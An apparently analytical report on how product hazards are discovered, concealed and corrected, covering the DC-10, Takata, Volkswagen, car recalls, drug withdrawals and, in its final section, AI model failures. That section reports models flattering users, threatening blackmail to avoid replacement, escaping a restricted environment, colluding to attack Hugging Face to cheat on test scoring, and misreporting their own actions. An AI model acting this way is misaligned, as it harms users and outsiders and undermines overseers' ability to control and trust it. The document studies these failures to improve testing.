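The hardest distinction is between a misjudged hazard and a withheld one, because in both cases the company has a bad test result in its files. The coder should check who received the result. If the company gave it to the regulator, it did not conceal the hazard from the regulator, even if it misjudged the hazard. Disagreement among staff isn't proof of concealment. For instance, some testers warned that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o model seemed off before a 2025 update, but managers can overrule a warning because they sincerely think it is wrong.

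The earlier test must also have shown the same hazard. A large test programme produces thousands of odd results, and after an accident somebody can usually find one that looks like a warning. A reasonable rule is to count an earlier result only if properly repairing the fault it revealed would also have prevented the accident.

Public documents usually make concealment look rarer than it is. If a company successfully hides a test result, an outsider sees only a clean test report or no report, and will conclude that the tests missed the hazard.

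### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-body airliner, entered service in August 1971. By then, FAA inspectors knew that a cargo door had blown off during certification tests in 1970, and the agency had ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* dates the failure to a pressure test in July 1970, the month before the aircraft first flew.

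The correction did not solve the problem. On the finished aircraft, an electric motor closed four latches on the rear cargo door. A worker then pushed down a handle, which slid a pin behind each latch, shut a small vent and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle, leaving the vent open so that the cabin could not build up dangerous pressure.

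On 12 June 1972 a worker in Detroit could not close the handle on a DC-10's cargo door with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The cockpit warning light stayed off, and the door blew out at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, cutting or jamming cables that ran through it to the tail, but the pilots landed the plane and all 67 people on board survived.

The accident showed that one weak linkage could defeat all the safeguards. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes a later test in which about 120 pounds of force closed the handle without the pins in place because the linkage bent. The same bending could turn off the warning light.

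Before the Windsor accident, airlines had also sent McDonnell Douglas more than a hundred reports of difficulty closing the door in service, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television programme. Two weeks before the accident, the company recommended heavier wiring for the motor after three airlines reported that the motor had failed to work the latches. Its bulletin, which the NTSB quotes, said that workers then had to latch the doors by hand, "resulting in flight delays". The company apparently saw the problem as a nuisance rather than a danger.

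On 3 March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. This time the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA had drafted an airworthiness directive after Windsor but instead let the manufacturer handle the repairs through bulletins that were not legally binding. Maintenance records for the Turkish aircraft wrongly showed that it had been fitted with a plate to stop workers from forcing the handle. The FAA says it is therefore unclear whether a directive would have prevented the crash.

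The best-known document in the case is a memo from 27 June 1972, in which Dan Applegate, an engineer at a subcontractor, warned his manager that he expected DC-10 cargo doors to come open within 20 years, usually destroying the aircraft. The memo is strong evidence that somebody understood the danger before the Paris crash. But Applegate wrote it after the Windsor accident, so it does not show what anyone believed when the aircraft went into service. According to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026), the subcontractor never sent the memo to McDonnell Douglas, and lawyers found it after the crash. If so, the manufacturer cannot have hidden that warning.

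The door is best classed as a hazard that was seen but misjudged. The 1970 test showed that it could blow off, the regulator knew this, and both the regulator and the manufacturer accepted a fix that proved inadequate. This classification would be wrong if the 1970 door failed for an unrelated reason. According to Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*, McDonnell Douglas maintained that the Windsor failure was an isolated incident, and it later tried in court to blame the airline for the Paris crash. The 1970 test and the hundred reports make it hard to accept that Windsor was an isolated incident.

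The collapsing floor was a separate hazard, and it is harder to classify. The NTSB found that other cargo compartments on the aircraft had vents to relieve the pressure on the floor above, but this one did not. The designers had evidently considered the danger in those other compartments. They may have thought this one didn't need vents, or they may never have checked.

A coder who relied only on the FAA's account of the two accidents could easily classify the door wrongly, because the account does not mention the 1970 test. It lists several flawed assumptions, including that workers could not stow the handle unless the door was locked, so the door would look like a hazard that nobody had tested for.

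### False results at Takata and Volkswagen

The evidence against Takata, a Japanese air bag maker, is much clearer. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) summarises the US criminal case. From about 2000 to 2015, Takata gave carmakers false test reports that concealed ruptures in its inflators, the devices that fill an air bag with gas. The company admitted this when it pleaded guilty to wire fraud in February 2017, and a court imposed $1 billion in penalties. Prosecutors also charged three executives, but the charges remain unproven.

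Takata's guilty plea is the decisive evidence for classifying the case as "seen and withheld". The company's inflators ruptured in tests and later on the road, but not necessarily for the same reason every time, so the plea alone isn't enough to classify each of the many Takata recalls separately. A coder would also have to compare the test failure with the failure in use.

The carmakers had asked for evidence that the inflators were safe, and the reports they received looked satisfactory. In their records, the hazard would appear as one that testers had looked for and not found, so an industry survey based on those records would count it as missed rather than concealed.

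Volkswagen deceived regulators without falsifying a test report, by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the engines concerned, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felony charges in the US.

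The test reports recorded real measurements, so an auditor with access to all of them would have found nothing wrong by comparing them. Somebody had to measure the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. University researchers raised the first questions, and regulators confirmed the problem by measuring emissions in use. Whether the pollution counts as a serious hazard depends on the threshold, but the method of concealment is relevant to any product that can detect a test.

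### Why the date of the evidence matters

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, often appears in discussions of concealed hazards. It went on sale in 1999, and its manufacturer voluntarily withdrew it in September 2004. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), critics alleged at a congressional hearing two months later that the FDA had been too slow to act on evidence of heart risks that it received in 2001.

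That allegation is about delay after release. The evidence reached the FDA two years after approval, so it can't show that trials before approval had revealed the hazard or that the company had hidden it from the agency then. To class rofecoxib as seen and withheld before release, a coder would need a trial result from before the 1999 approval that the company did not pass on. Evidence that the manufacturer misrepresented later trials, though serious, would not change the estimate of what the earlier ones found.

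The same rule applies to the DC-10. The 1970 test counts toward a measure of what testing found before release, while the 1972 memo and the repairs airlines failed to make count toward a measure of how quickly people respond.

### Thirteen failures in the car industry

Carmakers and their suppliers produce many documents to show that parts and vehicles meet the required standards. Deka and Sarkar studied how false or improper compliance records come to light. They collected 13 cases, made public from 2012 to 2024, in which this system of documentation had failed, and found that routine verification had uncovered none of them.

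| How the failure came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company reported it | 7 |
| A regulator's inspection or test | 2 |
| A customer or other outsider | 2 |
| An internal audit or whistleblower | 1 |
| Accidents | 1 |

Routine verification means checks such as a customer's review of a supplier's documents, an outside audit of the quality system, or the manufacturer's own sign-off of finished vehicles. It excludes inspections by regulators and special measurements by customers. Outsiders who measured or inspected something themselves did find failures. For example, Mitsubishi's improper fuel consumption tests came to light after Nissan, which sold some of the cars, noticed differences in the results.

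At least two of the seven reports by companies followed government orders. In January 2024 Japan's transport ministry ordered 85 companies to investigate their own applications for vehicle approval. Five manufacturers then reported irregularities, which the researchers count as a single case. Suzuki's 2016 report also followed a ministry order, issued after the Mitsubishi scandal. Ordering companies to search their files can apparently uncover failures that years of ordinary checks have missed.

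The researchers' choice of cases limits what the result can show. They used only the public record and counted each disclosure by a responsible organisation as one case. All 13 cases involved either a legal ruling or an admission by the company. Nine are from Japan, because the study concentrates on a series of certification scandals there. The researchers do not describe a systematic search for every eligible case.

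A collection like this could hardly include a case where routine verification worked. If a carmaker spots a false certificate when a delivery arrives, it will probably reject the parts and settle the matter privately. Even if routine checks caught 99% of false certificates, a study of the remaining scandals would include none of those successes. Deka and Sarkar acknowledge that their cases over-represent spectacular failures, but they still conclude that the record is an indictment of the verification system.

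Even a random sample of 13 would leave considerable doubt. If routine checks uncovered 20% of all such failures, a sample of 13 would still have about a 5% chance of including none that were found that way. Both researchers also disclose a commercial interest in the subject, as they are affiliated with a company that develops software for processing compliance documents in the car industry.

Many of the 13 cases did not involve a hidden hazard. Toyota submitted results from a fuel leak test that used a barrier weighing 1,800 kg instead of the required 1,100 kg, which made the test harsher. Suzuki used an unapproved method to measure resistance to motion, but its later tests indicated that it had not overstated fuel economy. At Nissan and Subaru, unqualified staff carried out the inspections. The study is therefore better evidence about how improper paperwork is discovered than about how often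 companies conceal dangers.

### Correcting the count

Suppose an industry eventually learns of 100 serious hazards in its products. The makers find 80 in tests and fix them before release, and the other 20 become public through accidents and complaints. Investigators then discover that 5 of those 20 had also appeared in tests.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Found in tests and fixed | 80 | 80 |
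| Found in tests but not fixed | 0 | 5 |
| First found in use | 20 | 15 |
| Share that tests revealed | 80% | 85% |

The field-discovery share falls from 20% to 15% because the definition excludes hazards that the maker already knew about. A regulator should use 15% to judge how well the tests work and 20% to measure how many hazards reached the public, since users were exposed to all 20 hazards.

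When nobody knows how many of the 20 late hazards had appeared in tests, the same figures give a range for the share that tests revealed, from 80% if none had to 100% if all had. The correction matters most in industries where most hazards surface late. If tests had found and fixed only 20 of the 100 hazards, the range would be 20% to 100%.

Missed and concealed hazards also need different remedies. Suppose a larger test programme would find a third of the hazards that existing tests miss. It would keep 5 of the 15 missed hazards from reaching users, but none of the 5 that testers had already seen. Disclosure and independent review could keep up to 5 concealed hazards from reaching users, possibly at much lower cost, because the evidence already exists.

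Disclosure would help most with withheld results, if reviewers see the original data. Takata's customers, for example, received false reports. A customer could ask for the raw measurements, send someone to watch the tests or have another laboratory repeat some of them. The metals industry already has a certificate that requires someone independent of the manufacturer to confirm the results. Deka and Sarkar recommend extending this principle to any certificate that many other companies rely on.

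Catching a misjudged result requires a reviewer who is free to disagree with the manufacturer. Disclosure alone was not enough in the DC-10 case, because the FAA knew about the 1970 failure and still certified the aircraft. A reviewer might have asked what would happen if a worker forced the handle. Answering that would have taken one more specific test, chosen because of the earlier result. Repeating the normal closing procedure thousands of times might never have revealed the danger.

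### Why famous cases cannot supply the real fraction

The 5 in this example is invented, and well-known scandals cannot supply a real figure. General Motors' faulty ignition switches and the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX are well documented because lawsuits and official inquiries brought internal records to light. Lawyers have more reason to pursue a case when they suspect a company knew of the danger, and evidence of concealment makes the case more likely to attract prosecutors, journalists and Congress. Much of the public record on the DC-10 came about this way. Bruce Page, a co-author of a book on the Paris crash, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he and his co-authors had used testimony obtained by lawyers.

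Concealment can seem much more common than it is if concealed hazards are investigated more often than others. Suppose companies concealed 50 of 1,000 hazards that surfaced after release, and 40% of the concealed hazards led to a detailed public investigation, compared with 2% of the others. The public would then have detailed records of 20 concealed hazards and 19 others. Anyone who studied only those 39 cases would conclude that companies had concealed about half of the hazards that surfaced after release, when the true share was 5%.

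There is also a bias in the other direction, because some companies conceal a hazard so well that nobody finds the test result, and others settle lawsuits before their files become public. So researchers can't correct the fraction from famous cases simply by reducing it. They would need to know how likely each kind of hazard is to be investigated, which depends on the concealed cases they cannot see.

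A better estimate would start with hazards that weren't chosen because they had caused a scandal. The chronologies that carmakers file with US recalls are a possible source, but each company writes its own and could leave out an embarrassing test, so they can give only a minimum for how many hazards were found before release. A regulator with the power to inspect internal files could instead choose 100 recalls at random and search the test records from before each product's release. If 25 of the hazards appeared in those records, the share for all recalls would probably be between about 17% and 35%, not counting hazards that companies knew about but whose records they had destroyed or never made.

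## How long correction takes after the first signal

Leaving some hazards for users to discover is tolerable only if somebody corrects them before they reach many more people. Correction often takes years. For 462 medicines withdrawn over harmful reactions, the median time from the first published report to the first withdrawal was six years. Japanese carmakers' recalls in fiscal 2024 came an average of 15.8 months after the first report. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 nine days after its first battery fire, but took 135 days to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash.

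### Four intervals

The time from release to repair has four parts:

- **Release to first signal** ends when somebody reports an event that the hazard caused.
- **Signal to recognition** ends when the maker or regulator suspects a real hazard and starts to check.
- **Recognition to official action** ends with a recall, withdrawal, warning or grounding.
- **Action to repair** ends when the product is fixed or out of use.

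Here the first signal is the first report of a hazard, which people can often identify only in hindsight. Drug safety specialists use "signal" more narrowly. According to *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*, the standard definition requires information that suggests a new link between a drug and an effect and is convincing enough to justify checking.

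| | Release to first signal | Signal to recognition | Recognition to official action | Action to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn | 4 years (median) | 3 years to withdrawal (median) | Included at left | |
| Cars recalled in Japan | 28.6 months from start of production (mean) | 11.4 months to recall (mean) | Included at left | 89% repaired by the end of the following fiscal year |
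| Cars in the US | | 19 months to an investigation (median) | 7 months (median investigation) | Remedy available within 60 days for 79% of recalls |
| Boeing 787 | 14 months | 9 days to grounding | Included at left | About 3 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 17 months | 135 days to US grounding | Included at left | 20 months |
| Security flaws in open-source software | 4 years to the fix (mean) | Included at left | Included at left | |

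Most records do not show when anyone recognised the hazard, so several figures cover more than one interval. The table is also a poor basis for comparing how quickly industries correct hazards, because it includes only drugs that left the market and two famous aircraft cases.

### Drugs: from first report to withdrawal

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) recorded when each medicine went on sale, when the reaction first appeared in the literature and when any country first withdrew the medicine. The median time was eight years from launch to first report and six years from first report to first withdrawal. For medicines launched after 1960, the medians were four years and three years.

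First reports have been arriving sooner after launch, but the researchers found no consistent fall in the time from report to withdrawal. Drugs whose adverse reactions were reported early were not withdrawn any faster after the report. Comparisons over time also make the intervals for newer drugs look shorter, because the last withdrawals in the study were in 2013. A drug launched in 2000 could be included only if it was withdrawn within 13 years.

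Many patients waited longer than these figures suggest, because the figures measure the time to the first withdrawal in any country. Only 43 of the 462 medicines left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, however, cites a median of about one year from first report to withdrawal. The result evidently depends on which drugs researchers include and which report they treat as the first.

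It is even harder to separate the delay before someone recognizes a hazard from the delay after. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, which tests a method for finding drug reactions in patient records, notes that there is little information on when reactions were added to labels and even less on when anyone first noticed a signal.

### Cars: from first report to recall

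In fiscal 2024, companies in Japan filed vehicle recalls an average of 11.4 months after the first report, according to Japan's transport ministry. They filed 58% of recalls within six months, but these covered only 9% of the vehicles. The 19 recalls that took more than four years covered 68%. Weighted by number of vehicles, the average delay was at least 36 months. But a few huge recalls can dominate a single year. In fiscal 2021, recalls that took more than four years covered only 12% of the vehicles.

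Importers seem to act much faster than domestic manufacturers, taking 6.8 months from first report to recall compared with 15.8. The ministry warns against comparing the two groups' times from production to first report, and the same problem should affect the time from report to recall. A domestic company investigates after its first report, which lengthens the delay, while a foreign manufacturer may have finished investigating before the importer's first report.

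Adding the two intervals removes much of this distortion. From the start of production to the recall, domestic manufacturers took 42.0 months and importers 37.9, so the gap shrinks from nine months to four. Even this comparison may favour importers, because the interval for an imported model can start when it first arrives in Japan.

In the US, Damavandi and Astvansh found a median of 567 days between the first complaint to NHTSA and the opening of an investigation. The median investigation then lasted 212 days. When a recall followed, the manufacturer had known of the defect for an average of 579 days. The regulator had intervened in these cases, so they were probably slower than recalls that companies began without pressure.

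Some of this delay was unavoidable. One complaint is rarely enough to show that a car has a defect, and 268 of the 577 investigations that NHTSA closed led to no recall. If the agency opened investigations sooner, it would probably investigate more false alarms.

*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the transport department's inspector general, provides better evidence of avoidable delay. The auditors examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed the agency's own time targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and the more detailed engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still unfinished, so the final averages would be higher. In a smaller sample from 2021, seven of eight investigations missed their targets,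 although preliminary evaluations had been open for a shorter average of 296 days.

NHTSA staff blamed the delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. They also said managers needed time to word their rejections of public petitions tactfully. Auditors found that 41% of the agency's records on possible defects had no priority score, including some about fires and fuel leaks. Without a score, staff can easily deal with a minor defect before a dangerous one.

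### From recall to repair

A recall doesn't fix a hazard until a remedy exists and owners get it. NHTSA reports that manufacturers had a remedy ready within 60 days for 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 through 2025, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Owners of about 31 million vehicles, or 21%, waited more than six months for a remedy. Manufacturers sometimes need that long to design replacement parts or make enough of them.

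The average completion rate for US vehicle recalls begun in 2024 was 73.4%. This is probably too high, because NHTSA leaves out recalls with less than five quarters of data unless they have already reached 100%. Completion rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment were all below 60%. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to manufacturers' ability to trace car owners through state registration records.

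In Japan, companies had repaired 57% of the vehicles recalled in fiscal 2023 by the end of that year and 89% a year later. Since May 2018, the government has barred cars with the most dangerous unrepaired Takata air bag inflators from passing the compulsory roadworthiness inspection. By March 2025, companies had repaired 98.7% of all the vehicles in the Takata recalls. Many of those repairs came before the rule, but the rule gives the remaining owners a strong reason to get the repair done.

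### Grounding an aircraft

Grounding an aircraft ends passengers' exposure before anyone knows how to repair the fault. Boeing needed about three months to get the 787 back into service, but the faulty batteries endangered no passengers in that time.

A quick response can still be inadequate, as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 the same system contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash.

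In both responses, the first official action came after nine days. A comparison of industries should therefore measure the time to the first action that actually removes the danger.

### Repairs by software update

Software companies can send a fix to every user over the internet or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days of a faulty GPT-4o update in 2025. Security flaws in open-source code still last four years on average, mainly because nobody has found them. Even flaws that are found quickly may not be fixed quickly, as with Anthropic's backlog of confirmed flaws.

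Users then have to install the fix. Until they do, the published fix can increase their risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

An easy repair does little to speed up the decision to recall a car. Companies in Japan filed 93 recalls in fiscal 2024 that they could fix by changing a program, but delivered only 10 of those fixes wirelessly. Some program changes also require a mechanic to inspect or replace parts, according to the ministry's summary. Recalls for faulty electronic controls came 10.6 months after the first report, hardly sooner than the 11.7 months for other parts. Wireless repair is more common in the US, where it fixed all or part of the problem in about 6.8 million of the 29 million vehicles recalled in 2024.

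### What lengthens the delay

Under-reporting slows recognition even when a hazard is common. Suppose a drug injures 100 people a year and the regulator starts to investigate after five reports. If doctors report every case, the fifth report arrives after about 18 days. If they report one case in ten, it arrives after six months, by which time the drug has injured about 50 people. Onakpoya and colleagues list several reasons doctors don't report cases, including lack of time, conflicts of interest and doubt about whether the drug was responsible.

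The reports that do arrive may be split between the regulator and the manufacturer. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received an average of 44 complaints about the problem, while the manufacturer had received 222. Most of the manufacturers' data reaches the agency as quarterly totals, at least three months after the harm.

The agency then has to find the few important reports among many. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed further review. It also received more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins from manufacturers. It opened only 88 formal investigations that year, partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall first. The inspector general found that the agency kept its information in several computer systems, which made it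 harder to follow a possible defect from one stage to the next.

People who have the same reports may still disagree about the cause. Reports of individual cases were the best evidence available for 71% of the drug withdrawals, and a company can reasonably argue that such cases might be coincidences. A formal study could settle the question, but patients would go on taking the drug in the meantime. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators consider temporary suspensions or restrictions, much like grounding an aircraft. However, some patients would lose a useful medicine because of a false alarm.

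A manufacturer also has financial reasons to keep doubting that a defect exists, since admitting one means paying for repairs, losing sales and possibly facing lawsuits. These incentives seem to have affected recalls in Japan. The maximum penalty for hiding a defect was 200,000 yen until 1998, but in 2003 the government raised the limit for companies to 200 million yen. Recalls rose from 204 in fiscal 2003 to 438 in fiscal 2004, when officials uncovered another case of concealment. Cars are unlikely to have become twice as defective in a year, so companies had probably been holding some recalls back.

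### When use grows during the delay

A delay does far more damage if the product is spreading quickly. Suppose a hazard injures 10 people a month when the first report arrives, and the number of injuries rises in proportion to use. Use doubles every six months, and correction takes 16 months, about the average for Japanese carmakers. The total number of injuries during the delay is:

10 × (6 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(16/6) − 1) ≈ 463

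With constant use, the total would be 10 × 16, or 160.

| Delay | Injuries if use is constant | Injuries if use doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 | 51 |
| 8 months | 80 | 132 |
| 16 months | 160 | 463 |
| 24 months | 240 | 1,298 |

Cutting the delay from 16 months to 8 prevents half of the injuries if use is constant, but 71% if use is doubling. An industry that could accept a 16-month delay while sales were steady might find it unacceptable for a product whose use is growing this fast.

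By the end of the 16 months, the product is injuring about 63 people a month. If the company then stops selling it and repairs 73% of the units in use, roughly the US completion rate for car recalls, the remaining units will still injure about 17 people a month, more than when the first report arrived. A company that could switch off the faulty product for every user at once would prevent those later injuries, but not the 463 before it decided to act.

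## AI models: which serious failures surfaced after release

Of eight serious AI failures from 2025 and 2026, developers found three before release, three surfaced after it, and two surfaced in between. These cases were selected because they were serious and well documented, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of failures surface after release, but they do show what the tests lacked.

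The evidence on forecasting is better. One method, which replays real conversations with a new model, correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons, though its estimates of how often a failure would occur were less reliable. Conventional tests are also weakened because models can usually recognise them.

### Eight failures and where they appeared

The list covers failures that could contribute to death, grave injury or comparable damage, and that the developer has acknowledged. It leaves out quality problems that were not safety hazards, even if users found them. For example, users complained for six weeks in 2026 about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company blamed three unrelated changes to the product, and no change to the underlying model.

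| Failure | Made public | Where it first appeared | Did existing tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged bad decisions | April 2025 | Use after release | No |
| Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail | May 2025 | Tests before release | Yes |
| Grok posted extremist messages | July 2025 | Use after release | Unclear |
| ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations | August 2025 | Probably use after release | Unclear |
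| Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions | June 2026 | Tests before release | Yes |
| An OpenAI model worked around its restrictions | July 2026 | Internal use | No |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | An evaluation | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misled users and acted without permission | September 2026 | Before the planned release | Probably |

Grok's messages are a borderline case, because they were offensive but may not have endangered anyone.

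### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Training scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The update added a score based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

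The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Managers decided to release the update because of the good results from users.

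A larger A/B test would probably have given the same misleading result, because it measured whether users approved of the model, and a sycophantic model is good at winning approval. Testers could have checked for sycophancy directly, with fairly little effort, by describing a plainly bad plan to the old and new versions and comparing how often each one endorsed it.

The failure was therefore a known kind of harm that the release tests did not cover. The testers' unease is weak evidence that testing had found the hazard and OpenAI misjudged it, because the testers were bothered by the model's tone and style, and fixing those might not have stopped it from endorsing dangerous decisions.

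By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with its GPT‑4o update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully in place for only a few days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. Such changes in use can make a test plan outdated even if the model stays the same.

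### Old instructions and long conversations

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted extremist messages and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a software update on 7 July that had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off.

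If that explanation is right, testing the model without those instructions would not have revealed the problem. To find it, the developer would have had to test the complete system again after the update. As with cloud services, it makes sense to count such a change as a new release.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", which suggests that it found the problem through use but does not rule out a laboratory test after release.

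OpenAI could not have found this hazard with short tests, however many it ran. If a safeguard tends to fail only after 100 messages, testing it in a million three-message conversations will reveal no failures.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company improved the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that undesirable responses fell by 65% to 80%. It also created new tests for this update and used them to compare the version of 15 August with the one it launched on 3 October. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put the new model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%.

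Seven months later OpenAI was still working on the problem and had turned to cases where the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, so the last one looked harmless by itself. It gave ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of danger, which are kept for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in its tests of long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to others. It does not give the rates themselves, and the company designed the tests to be hard, so the results do not show how often the safeguards still fail in ordinary use.

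### Failures found before release

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety test results. One of the best-known findings comes from the card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Testers gave the model access to fictional emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*).

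The software developer Simon Willison quotes the card's figure of 84% for runs in which the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values. The rate was higher when the replacement's values seemed to differ. Willison writes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models and found that the problem was not unique to its own.

The 84% figure is the frequency of blackmail in a situation that testers built to provoke it. To estimate how often users would encounter such behaviour, a researcher would also need to know how often a model in real use finds compromising information about someone who is about to shut it down. But because the test identified the hazard, if a released model blackmailed someone in similar circumstances, the case would count as harm from a known hazard, not as a field discovery.

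Claude Mythos 5 was also released with a hazard that its developer had already found. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. The model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic released the model after judging its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier one.

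In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it found that the model had become worse in two respects. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was not always honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

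A cancelled model, like an abandoned drug, usually leaves no public record, but OpenAI discussed this one with reporters. If companies quietly retrain most models that fail a test, the list above greatly undercounts failures found before release.

### Two cases between testing and release

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI discovered it while its own staff were using a model that could work on a task for hours or days. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was asked to post some results only in the company's private chat, but instead spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and published the results on a public website. Other people had used its method before OpenAI removed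 the post.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. When engineers replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones that the company judged minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

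Customers had not received this model, so the case is not a field discovery as defined here. The company's planned tests did not find the failure either. Recording internal use as a separate stage would be most informative, since such use can reveal a failure while only, for example, a few hundred people have access.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began experiments in which tens of thousands of AI agents attempted cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's computers. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how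 the test was scored so that they could cheat.

Under the rule applied to drug trials, the break-in counts as a hazard found in testing. Unlike trial volunteers, though, Hugging Face had not agreed to take a risk. The break-in should therefore be left out of the share of hazards first found in use, but included in any count of hazards that harmed outsiders. It also shows that testing a capable agent requires safety precautions, as a test flight does.

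OpenAI probably knew about part of the hazard before the cybersecurity experiments began. In its post of 20 July, it said it had restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier, so it had presumably already seen that model evade restrictions. It did not mention large numbers of agents working together, so that part may have been new.

In a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty in its estimates because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

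### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If developers could predict rare failures from a modest number of tests, they would rely less on users to reveal them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this by recording more than a pass or a fail for each test. A model's answer to the same question varies, so a question that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer to each question, then look at how the highest probability grows as they ask more questions.

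They found that the growth often follows a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability for the worst of *n* questions, then approximately:

−log p = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions in the test, then apply the formula to a larger *n*. In a hypothetical example, a developer has asked 1,000 questions and wants to predict the results for 100,000.

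| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
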